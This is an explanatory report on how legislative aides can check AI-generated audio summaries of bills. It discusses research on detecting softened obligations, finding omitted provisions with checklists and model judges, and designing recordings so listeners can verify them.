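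The human checkers in that study also had trouble. Only 24% of the paid online workers passed its attention checks, and in a sample of the passages they marked as wrong, slightly over half contained no error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a detail as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description. An aide who searches a 300-page bill for "compensation" and finds nothing could make the same mistake.

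### When "shall" becomes "may"

No published test appears to measure how often automatic checks catch a change of force in a bill summary, such as "must" becoming "may". In the BillSum test used by Chen and colleagues, the judge could count a softened duty as inaccurate, but the criteria don't specifically mention this error. *From Tokens to Semantics* lists ten error types, including dropped qualifiers and overgeneralization, but has no category for a duty that becomes a permission.

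The closest research, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examines how certain sentences sound after AI models rewrite them. Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and Belem and colleagues counted the pair as a tie if it gave opposite answers.

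Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of scientific findings when it paraphrased them, and 75% when it rewrote them as news. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 38% and 44%. A podcast script is probably closer to news than to a plain paraphrase.

Claude raised the certainty of 20% of sentences in the radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases. A podcast script may also go through several revisions, so similar errors could accumulate.

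Certainty and obligation are different. In a radiology report, "may" expresses doubt, but in "the agency may audit clinics" it grants a power. The method for comparing certainty should still be easy to adapt to obligation. A judge would see the provision and the statement without labels and choose which one places the stronger obligation on the clinic, then repeat the comparison with the order swapped. Nobody seems to have tested this on bills. People in Belem and colleagues' study often disagreed about certainty, but they might agree more about the strength of "shall" and "encouraged".

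*Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (2022) uses six labels for the force of language in lease contracts: obligation, entitlement, permission, prohibition, no obligation and no entitlement. Each label applies to a particular party, since a tenant's duty to pay rent is also the landlord's right to receive it. In the clinic bill, most clinics have an obligation to report and small ones have "no obligation", the agency has permission to audit, and patients are under a prohibition on private lawsuits. An aide who labels the provision and the statement separately will notice that "encouraged" doesn't match "obligation".

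Software can already do part of the labeling for duties to report something. The models in *EURO-5K* (2026) search European Union legislation for these duties. Between 85% and 87% of the passages they pick out do contain one, though the models miss some.

Searching only for binding words won't work. "No clinic may destroy its records" contains "may" but is a prohibition, and "a report is due within 72 hours" is a duty with no binding word. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that small language models make this kind of mistake, treating words like "must" as a sign of obligation whatever the context. When the researchers substituted weaker expressions, the models identified obligations much less often, even when there was clearly a duty.

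Larger models have trouble with the logic of rules too. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even the best models it tested were inconsistent on basic steps, such as inferring that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. It also reports that negation was especially difficult. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply real US rules, including tax and housing law, to specific cases. The best scores on the hardest cases were about 45%. Comparing "shall" with "encouraged" is much easier, but checking a script that states what a particular clinic would owe requires similar reasoning.

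The most direct way to check force is to ask about it separately. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs*, one check on each formal rule is whether its obligations, permissions and negations are in the right place, and a rule that fails gets no further checks. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty, including whether a summary leaves out words like "may" or "suggests". An aide could write similar questions for bills, asking whether the script presents a duty as optional or a power as a duty.

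An office can test whether its judge detects such changes. *ACES* (2022) tested measures of translation quality by swapping or deleting words such as "must" and "might" in correct translations. An aide could do the same with 20 correct statements about a bill, changing "must" to "can" in ten and leaving the rest unchanged. If the judge detects only six of the ten changes, the aide should compare the binding words by hand.

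## Finding the provisions a summary left out

Checking each of the eight statements in the script about the clinic bill reveals the invented compensation fund and the word "encouraged", but not the missing ban on private lawsuits, because none of them is about lawsuits. To find an omission, a checker has to start from the bill and look for each provision in the script.

Omissions are probably common enough to justify the extra work of looking for them. For summaries of court opinions, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) cites evidence that gaps in coverage can be even larger than problems with faithfulness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI-drafted medical notes. Nobody seems to have made a similar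 count for summaries of bills.

### The provision checklist

A *provision checklist* is a list of the bill's provisions, drawn from the bill itself. An aide can make one and use it as follows:

1. Go through the bill one section at a time and write a line for each provision, with its section number, who has to act, the binding word, the action, any conditions and the date. Give each exception its own line. If the section amends another law, look up that law and write down what changes.
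2. Mark any section that contains no provision, such as the title. A section with neither a line nor a mark is one the aide has skipped.
3. Grade each provision's importance by a written rule, before reading the script.
4. Look for each provision in the script and copy out the words that convey it. If there are none, the provision is missing.
5. Record each provision as right, wrong or missing, and put the important ones at the top of the list.

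The grading comes before the script because someone who has just heard a fluent summary may treat whatever it left out as minor.

The checklist should never come from another summary, because that summary will have gaps too. Researchers often use clinicians' notes as answer keys for summaries of consultations. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 notes written by clinicians, drawn from two collections, with transcripts of the consultations. All 98 had at least one significant discrepancy, and the averages for the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Some of these notes are brief by design, so not every gap is a mistake, but they would still make a poor answer key. A sponsor's one-page summary of the clinic bill might well leave out the ban on lawsuits, and a checklist based on it would then omit the ban too.

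With the checklist done, the coverage score can give more weight to the important provisions:

coverage = weight of the provisions conveyed correctly ÷ weight of all provisions

The table shows the scores for the script about the clinic bill. The written rule gives a weight of 3 to any provision that sets the bill's main duty, exempts someone from that duty, or takes away a right or power. All other provisions get a weight of 1.

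| No. | Provision | Weight | In the script | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Duty to report within 72 hours | 3 | Wrong (softened) | 0 |
| 2 | Exemption for small clinics | 3 | Wrong (overstated) | 0 |
| 3 | Fines up to $5,000 a day | 1 | Right | 1 |
| 4 | Power to audit | 1 | Right | 1 |
| 5 | No private lawsuits | 3 | Missing | 0 |
| 6 | Override of local rules | 3 | Missing | 0 |
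| 7 | Records kept for 90 days, not 30 | 1 | Right | 1 |
| 8 | $12 million authorized | 1 | Wrong (overstated) | 0 |
| 9 | Encrypted data excluded | 1 | Missing | 0 |
| 10 | Yearly report | 1 | Missing | 0 |
| 11 | Start date | 1 | Right | 1 |
| 12 | Expiry after five years | 1 | Missing | 0 |
| | Total | 20 | | 4 |

The script conveys 4 of the 12 provisions correctly, which is a score of 33% if every provision counts equally. With the weights, it scores 4 points out of 20, or 20%. The weighted score is lower because the script conveys none of the four most important provisions correctly.

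Giving half credit for the three misreported provisions would raise the unweighted score to 46%. That seems too generous because one of the three is the bill's main duty. The list of wrong and missing provisions is more useful than any of these percentages.

### Asking a model whether anything is missing

A quicker check would be to give a model the bill and the script and ask whether the script leaves out anything important. Fox and colleagues tested this approach on the kind of notes that "AI scribes" write after listening to a medical consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 copies the error was a missing fact, and in 202 it was something added or altered. The main results cover 495 of the pairs, 293 of them with omissions.

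Eight versions of a model judge then graded the notes against the transcripts. All eight used the same model from the GPT family and differed in three ways:

- whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also looked for missing information;
- whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10; and
- whether it ran once or eight times.

Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge could tell the flawed note from the clean one:

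discrimination = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a judge scores the flawed note lower in 40 of 100 pairs, higher in 20, and the same in 40. If each tie counts as half, the judge's discrimination is (40 + 20) ÷ 100 = 0.60. A perfect judge would get 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The judge that scored 0.50 did no better than chance. It only checked whether the transcript supported the note, and a note with a missing fact can pass that test. The 0.63 is more worrying because that judge was looking for omissions and had eight tries.

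An aide with a spoken summary has no perfect version to compare it with, so a judge's detection rate (the share of flawed notes it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of clean notes it flags) matter more in practice. The two yes-or-no judges that looked for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The judges that gave scores flagged far fewer notes. The best of them flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

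Rewording the prompt and automatically searching for better prompts didn't solve the problem either. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text to point at. A judge can quote an invented examination and find that the transcript doesn't support it, but it has nothing to quote when an allergy is missing.

Language models have this weakness outside medicine too. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The table shows some of the F1 scores, out of 100, which combine the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

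| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 |

Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to find a single important omission in a summary.

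Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to others in its input, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Putting a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised Claude's average score from 66.9 to 83.3. An aide can't use that fix, because they would need to know what is missing to place the placeholder.

These models are old, and ordinary file-comparison software could have solved the task. Such software doesn't help with a podcast script, which rewords almost everything. Some evidence suggests that newer models still have trouble noticing what is missing, although it comes from pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of what a picture showed and asked models whether the part was visible. Nine models answered correctly for 40% to 70% of the edited pictures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47%, while people were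 right 98% of the time.

### Checking fact by fact

Fox and colleagues got their best results by replacing "Is anything missing?" with many small questions. For the clinic bill, one would be "Does the script convey that patients may not bring private lawsuits?" A judge can answer that by searching the script for that specific provision.

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works much like the provision checklist:

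1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. A model audits the list, drops weak or duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and gives a separate verdict on it.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also tested a prompt that has a model list the facts and check each one in a single call. The automatic search had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked well only once the model could reason before answering.

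| | Best scoring judge | Pipeline | Single call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What a flag contains | A score | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Both new methods did better on critical omissions. The pipeline flagged 40% of them and the single call flagged 59%. The single call cost about 5 cents a note and the pipeline cost 45 cents. But the single call's flag is just a score below 10, so the reader still has to find what is missing. For an aide, the pipeline's flag would often be worth the extra 40 cents.

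A flag from either method is much better evidence than the absence of one. Suppose 100 of 200 notes contain an omission. The pipeline would flag about 25 of the flawed notes and 3 of the clean ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be correct. Of the 172 notes it passed, 75 (44%) would contain an omission.

The number of omissions caught depends heavily on how the verdicts are combined. Clean notes conveyed 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission conveyed 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes a note's share. On a subset of notes set aside for testing, flagging notes whose share fell below a cutoff caught 7.6% of those with omissions. Flagging any note that was missing a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

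Giving a judge model the list of facts isn't enough if it still returns one overall score. Adding the list raised the model's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63, while separate verdicts on each fact in a similar list reached 0.79. An office that gives a model its checklist and asks for a coverage grade out of 10 would therefore lose most of the benefit. The coverage grades that Dutta and colleagues collected for podcast scripts were also single scores.

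The pipeline's coverage score was poor at catching added or altered content, with a discrimination of 0.66. A script can include an invented compensation fund without leaving out any provision, so an aide also needs to check the script's statements.

### What may not carry over to bills

A consultation note is supposed to be nearly complete, but a 12-minute recording about a 300-page bill has to leave most of it out. The pipeline's rule would flag almost every such recording, so only the names of the missing provisions would be useful.

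Real summaries also have more than one gap. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, 87 of which had an omission verified by reviewers. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes, but also 22% of the notes that the reviewers had cleared. The single call flagged 85% of the flawed notes and 44% of the cleared ones. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the reviewers missed. In 34 of the 45 flawed notes that the pipeline flagged, it named the same missing fact as the reviewers. An office that wants to use either method should test it on bills first, because the error rates from medicine probably won't hold for legislation.

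Bills may be easier than conversations to turn into a list because they have numbered sections and formal wording, but amendments to other laws will be harder.

The choice of model also matters. The eight judges had no room to reason. A Gemini model that could reason, and was told to look for missing information without a list of facts, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and under 4% of the clean ones. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content. Today's best models may be better still at finding omissions without a list, but it would be unwise to assume that the gap has closed.

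The evidence for the pipeline also comes from people with an interest in it. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially. A physician sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best of the eight judges, but that physician co-wrote the paper. Fox and colleagues did release the data and prompts, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

People may not share the models' difficulty with finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. Both rates are low, but they suggest that an aide working through a checklist by hand could do at least as well on omissions as on false statements.

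### When a model writes the checklist

An aide with a 300-page bill will want a model to draft the checklist, but the checklist can leave out provisions too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging whether a single word fit the rule than at listing all the words that did. Across Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, the F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

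Asking another model to review the draft may not help much. In the same study, models that reviewed a list noticed planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. An aide who deletes the errors a reviewer finds could end up with a shorter checklist that is no more complete.

Letting the model reason first closed the gap almost completely for GPT-5.1, but only where a simple rule defined the list, such as "contains a double letter". No such rule defines which provisions are important. It is probably better to give the model one section of the bill at a time and ask what provisions that section contains. This is closer to judging than to listing, and the aide can see whether any section has no entry. Chen and colleagues did not test this approach on bills.

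Fox and colleagues had more success with model-written lists. Their model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for 27 invented consultations. With real recordings, serious problems remained in 19 of 57 lists until changes to the prompt, the input and the correction rules reduced that number to 4. The model's lists averaged 42 facts, compared with 24 for the human ones. A checklist with too many provisions is better than one with too few, because an aide can give the trivial ones a low grade.

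The middle of a long bill deserves extra attention. *ARC* (2025) found that models' summaries of long legal opinions favored material from the beginning and end of the source. A bill's exemptions could easily be in the middle. A model that reads the whole bill at once to draft the checklist may also favor the beginning and end.

An office could reuse one checklist for every recording about a bill, updating it when the bill changes, so that the work of building it is spread over several summaries. Sharing one list of facts among notes on the same consultation similarly cut the pipeline's cost from 45 to 14 cents a note.

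### Other ways to look for omissions

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source instead of reading the summary. A language model can calculate how probable a text is, given another text. Their method keeps the summary the same, changes one fact in the source, and measures the difference:

dependence = average log-probability of the summary's words given the real source − the same average given the changed source

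Suppose an aide changes the fine in the clinic bill from $5,000 a day to $8,000. The script's "$5,000 a day" becomes less probable, so the dependence is high. If the aide instead changes the bill to let patients sue, the probability of the script should barely change because the script doesn't mention lawsuits, and this low dependence suggests that it left out the bill's provision on them.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this method on 80 facts from a set of meeting transcripts. Each fact had one summary that included it and one that left it out. Their score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With several replacements for each fact, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model. The best alternative they tried scored 0.64.

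Rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affects the probabilities. Adjusting for this lowered the scores to between 0.59 and 0.62. That could make the method unreliable for podcast scripts. The test also used only 3,500 characters of each source, less than two printed pages. Someone still has to choose which facts to change.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences, to predict which sentences clinicians would reflect in their summaries. For a new AI summary, the software picks the 100 sentences from the record that seem most important and uses a language model to check whether the summary covers each one. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

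Two clinicians reviewed the software's top ten suggested omissions for each of 25 summaries. Of these 250 suggestions, 141 were confirmed by at least one clinician. When a general language model judged importance instead, the figure was 83. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the software missed, because that would have required the clinicians to read the full records.

Software that ranks a bill's provisions could learn from the human-written summaries in BillSum, though nobody seems to have built it. Those summaries are a sensible starting point, but the software could rank an unusual provision low because past summaries contain nothing like it.

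*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes the design closest to what an aide needs. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial, and the project's transcripts averaged about 3,760 lines. One model extracts the key facts, each with the page and line numbers that support it, and another marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in a summary. The user can click on a citation to see the original words, and decides what to change.

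The prototype can also compare two summaries. It highlights facts that appear in both or in only one, and lists those missing from both. This list is the most useful part for a bill, because an aide who generates two recordings and compares them will notice when only one mentions the ban on lawsuits, but not when both leave it out.

| Method | Who or what decides importance | What the user gets | Main drawback for bills |
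| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline by Fox and colleagues | A model with a written rule | The missing facts, with grades | Missed most planted omissions |
| COVERAGE-TRACE by Karkehabadi and colleagues | The user, one fact at a time | A score for each fact | Sensitive to wording |
| OmitEHR by Lin and colleagues | Past summaries | Source sentences, ranked | May undervalue unusual provisions |
| Deposition tool by Farzi and colleagues | A model, then the user | The missing facts, with citations | No test with users |

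The deposition tool is the best model for an office to copy because someone who knows what the summary is for decides what is important, and the citations make each entry quick to verify. However, Farzi and colleagues have not shown that the tool saves time or catches more omissions.

### Who decides what is important

Grades of importance are unreliable without a written rule. Two models from the same family graded 171 details from the medical consultations without one, and agreed on 66% of them. That sounds reasonable, but graders who use the same grade most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

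kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models agreed on 66% of the details but would have agreed on about 59% by chance, so their kappa was only (0.66 − 0.587) ÷ (1 − 0.587) ≈ 0.18.

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rule under which a detail is critical if getting it wrong could change what a clinician does next or remove a safeguard, supporting if it would only weaken the record, and otherwise peripheral. With the rule, the kappa was 0.66. However, this second test used models from two different families and a larger set of 683 details, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement. In a comparison closer to the original one, the kappa with the rule was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

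A rule makes grades more consistent, but it can't establish what the grades should be. Even Lin and colleagues' two clinician reviewers, who both had the patient's health as their goal, often disagreed. Of the 141 omissions that at least one of them confirmed, both confirmed only 71.

Legislators don't necessarily share a goal, so they have more reason to disagree about which provisions matter. The clinic bill's override of local rules may be decisive for a legislator whose city has stricter rules, but trivial to one whose district has no rules of its own. The expiry date has a weight of 1 in the example, but a legislator who would support the bill only as a temporary measure needs to hear about it first.

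These choices can change the score greatly. If the weight of 3 goes to the fines, the audits, the record-keeping change and the start date, and everything else gets 1, the same script earns 12 points out of 20, and its coverage rises from 20% to 60%. A company that chooses its own weights could make almost any summary look good, so a coverage score means little unless the weights are given with it.

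People are much less likely to dispute the list of provisions than the weights. Legislators who disagree about whether patients should be able to sue can still agree that the bill bars them from suing. Offices from different parties could therefore share one checklist and each assign their own weights. Farzi and colleagues plan a similar feature for their tool, which would let users add facts and mark some as vital.

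For a short bill, the aide can avoid most of the problem by giving the legislator every missing provision, in writing or at the end of the recording. The five that the clinic script omits would take about 20 seconds to read out. A summary of a long bill might omit hundreds, so someone has to choose which ones to pass on.

When two people in the office disagree about a provision, it is safer to include it, because an aide has more to lose by leaving out a decisive provision than by including a dull one. Fox and colleagues instead used the lower of two grades, because they did not want to exaggerate how serious the omissions were. In Lin and colleagues' review, counting every omission that either clinician confirmed would have given about six per summary, instead of the three that both confirmed.

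## Designing the audio so that a listener can check it

A checklist is of little use to a legislator who is driving and doesn't have the bill. The recording can give the listener something to check while listening or look up later. The table lists the main ways to do this and the time each adds, assuming 150 spoken words a minute.

| Design choice | What a listener can check | Cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
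| One sentence of the bill read word for word | Whether the bill supports a claim | About 10 seconds each | Good, from spoken trivia answers |
| Section numbers spoken aloud | Where to find the provision | 2 or 3 words each | None on their own |
| The bill's own "shall" or "may" | Whether a rule is binding | Almost nothing | None |
| A separate voice for the bill's words | Which words are commentary | Some attention | Indirect, from dictation |
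| A spoken list of omissions | What to look up or ask about | 11 seconds for five provisions | None |
| One narrator instead of two hosts | Claims made outright, not assumed in a question | A duller recording | None |
| Pauses and chapters | One provision at a time | A few seconds each | Mixed for pauses, none for chapters |
| Questions by voice | Anything the listener thinks to ask | Up to a minute each | None on whether they expose errors |
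| A transcript linked to the bill | Every statement | A screen and a free hand | People rarely open links in written answers |

### What current products show

Some products make their written answers easier to check than their audio. Adobe's written answers have clickable citations showing the document's title, section and page number. Adobe's *Create podcasts* describes an editable podcast transcript that follows the audio, but does not mention citations. Microsoft's *Generate audio overviews with Copilot in OneDrive* also describes a transcript, but does not mention links to the source.

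Google does not mention a transcript of its Audio Overviews on its help page. Users can look up quotes and citations in the notebook while the audio plays, but they have to find the passage that matches what the hosts just said. Google and Adobe already link their written answers to the source, so they could probably do the same for a podcast transcript.

### Reading the bill's own words aloud

The best evidence on spoken sources comes from *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), in which online workers judged an AI system's answers to 40 factual questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one.

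Some workers heard only the answer. Others also heard how confident the system was, as in "I am 60 percent confident". A third group heard the answer, the confidence, and evidence from Wikipedia with the article's title. The evidence was a sentence copied from the article, a human-written paraphrase of the same length, or a longer passage. The table shows how often workers judged the answers correctly, with 75 workers in each condition.

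| What the workers got | Heard | Read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| With one copied sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| With a paraphrase | 71.3% | not tested |
| With a longer passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

One copied sentence worked best for listeners. The longer passage helped readers more, but listeners did little better with it than with the confidence figure alone, and nearly 65% of them found the responses too long. The paraphrase was as short as the copied sentence but contained more information, which may have made it harder to follow. A spoken summary should therefore quote one sentence of the bill after an important claim and leave the full section to the transcript.

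Listeners who heard the copied sentence still accepted 34% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for those who heard only the system's confidence. Many errors came from evidence that sounded relevant. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and quoted a sentence about 30 teams playing in two leagues of 15. Many people accepted that answer even though the quote contained the right one, 15. Similarly, if a host wrongly linked the clinic bill's fine to audits and then quoted the sentence on fines, a listener who recognized "$5,000 a day" might not notice the mismatch.

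A few words can be enough to make a statement checkable. The table shows two statements from the clinic script rewritten this way, assuming each provision is in the section with the same number.

| Original statement | Checkable version | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Clinics are encouraged to report data breaches within 72 hours." | "Under section one, clinics 'shall report data breaches within 72 hours.'" | 10 → 11 |
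| "The bill spends twelve million dollars." | "Section eight authorizes twelve million dollars but doesn't appropriate it." | 6 → 10 |

The five added words take two seconds to say. Most of them correct the error about money, so an accurate script would need them anyway.

The quotation gives an aide an exact phrase to search for, though "shall" may sound stiff in a podcast. Software can also confirm that the quoted words are in the bill, which it can't do for a paraphrase. But an exact quotation can still mislead. This one leaves out the exemption for small clinics, which the host should mention in the next sentence.

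### Getting the section numbers right

A phrase like "the bill makes clear that" sounds authoritative but doesn't help a listener find the provision. Chatbots often refer to sources this vaguely. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed about 369,000 exchanges in which a user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Nearly 32% of the chatbots' answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

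A section number is more useful, although nobody seems to have tested whether hearing one helps people catch errors. In the experiment by González and colleagues, everyone who heard evidence also heard the article's title, so the effect of naming the source can't be separated from the effect of hearing the evidence.

Models can also get section numbers wrong. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested AI models that were asked to cite a source after each sentence. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni, cited at least one valid source in 82% of its responses about documents. But hiding the passages it cited affected its responses less than hiding the passages that the paper's own method had identified as important. When the model cited a time span in an audio file, it copied the example from the prompt in 32 of 120 responses.

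A prompt that uses "section 4" as its example could produce a script that keeps citing section 4. Having software insert the section numbers from the provision checklist is safer than asking the model that writes the script to supply them.

### Separating the bill from the commentary

Listeners can't see quotation marks, so one voice could read only from the bill while another explains it. A remark such as "so that's basically optional" would then clearly be commentary. No experiment seems to have tested this design, but a study of dictation software tested other audible signals.

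In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) had 48 people read sentences aloud, listen to the speech recognition software's transcription, and decide whether it matched what they had said.

| Playback | Correct judgments | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Slower only when the software was unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
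| Beep first when the software was unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |
| Always slower | 76% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the uncertain sentences gave the best result and added 7% to the time, while the beep added 20% and didn't help. The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between slowing only the uncertain sentences and slowing everything, which is modest evidence that a signal works better when it is rare.

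The participants also had a big advantage over a legislator, because they knew what the sentence should have been. They located 62% of the missing words, which suggests that people can hear a gap when they know what belongs there. But they located only 2% of the added words.

A spoken summary could slow down for statements that an automatic check has flagged. In the experiment by González and colleagues, about half of the people who heard only the answer suggested a voice that changed with the system's certainty. But listeners may misunderstand confidence signals. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took high confidence to mean that the system had already "double-checked" its answer. A phrase such as "our check could not find this in the bill" would be clearer than a percentage.

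### One narrator or two hosts

No published experiment appears to compare how well listeners catch errors with one narrator and with two hosts. A single narrator has less reason to ask questions that assume an invented provision is in the bill. The narrator might also have more time to cover the bill. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) observed that Microsoft's two-host version is usually shorter than its single-narrator version, and the hosts spend some of that time reacting to each other.

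In Gemini Notebook, though, the only single-speaker format is "The Brief", which holds at most 300 words, or 25 for each provision of the clinic bill. An office that wants one narrator may have to accept many more omissions.

Two voices could help if one only reads the bill and the other only explains it. Today's products use the second voice mainly to make the conversation livelier.

### Announcing what is missing

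Quotations and section numbers help only with provisions that the recording mentions. To alert the listener to the others, it could include a list:

"This recording did not cover the ban on private lawsuits, the override of local rules, the exclusion of encrypted data, the yearly report or the expiry date."

This takes 27 words, or about 11 seconds. The wording matters because a listener who heard only "the section on lawsuits" would not learn that the bill bans them. For a long bill, the recording could say how many provisions it leaves out, name the few most important ones, and refer the listener to a written list.

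The list should come from the provision checklist, since models are poor at noticing what is missing. It also needs updating whenever the script changes, or the recording might list a provision as covered after someone has cut it.

We don't know whether listeners would act on such a list. It could alert them to provisions they had no reason to expect, but a legislator may forget all five items by the end of the drive, so a written copy would help.

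### Why length and order matter

Errors may be more common near the end of a long recording. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models write both short and long summaries of documents of roughly 750 to 6,000 words, with the long summaries running up to 30% of the document's length. They split each summary into five equal parts and used software to score, from 0 to 1, how well the document supported the facts in each part.

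The last part usually scored lowest, even in many short summaries, and the decline tended to be worse in long ones. The table shows some average scores for long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Source and method | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, written in one go | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia, written in pieces and merged | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
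| Government reports, written in one go | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the last part is about 10 points (0.10) below the average of the other four. The government reports are the study's closest material to legislation. The last part of their long summaries scored 2 to 7 points below the rest across documents of different lengths.

This decline doesn't always happen. Human-written news summaries dipped in the middle but recovered toward the end, and one of the four models, Mistral 7B, mostly avoided the problem in long summaries. Yang and colleagues suspect that as a summary grows, many models attend more to what they have already written and less to the source. Mistral's attention was more even, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

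The same set of scores appears under Llama in one of the paper's tables and under GPT-4o mini in another, so the general pattern is more reliable than the results for each model. All four models are also old and were cheap to run, and today's best models may have less trouble. But a 12-minute recording has about 1,800 words, while the long summaries of the longest Wikipedia articles in the length test averaged only about 750 to 925.

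Writing the summary in pieces reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.0. AdaCAD, a method designed to keep a model closer to its source, raised the scores of the first four parts to about 0.80 but left the last at 0.64. An overall average would have shown the improvement but not the low score at the end.

For a bill, this suggests a few changes:

- Write the script a few sections at a time. Each piece needs the bill's definitions and any exceptions from elsewhere in the bill, or the model may describe a duty without knowing who is exempt.
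- Put the main duty, its exemptions and any lost rights first. A script that follows the order of the clinic bill would leave the encryption exclusion, start date and expiry date for the end.
- Keep the recording short, but add the list of omissions, since a shorter script will leave out more.
- Produce that list separately, so that it isn't the last thing a model writes in a long script.

Yang and colleagues tested only the first of these, and they did not test it on bills. Their method also merged the pieces into one summary, which could introduce new errors.

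### Pauses, chapters and playback speed

A script written in pieces could easily have chapters, one for each main provision. González and colleagues cite research suggesting that people concentrate best on listening material of 30 seconds to two minutes. Chapters of that length would let a listener replay the part about penalties without searching through the recording. Each chapter could also begin with a section number, so the hosts wouldn't need to repeat it in every sentence.

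Pauses alone are less promising because they had mixed results in the listening experiments. But a pause after each chapter would at least give the listener a chance to stop the recording and ask a question.

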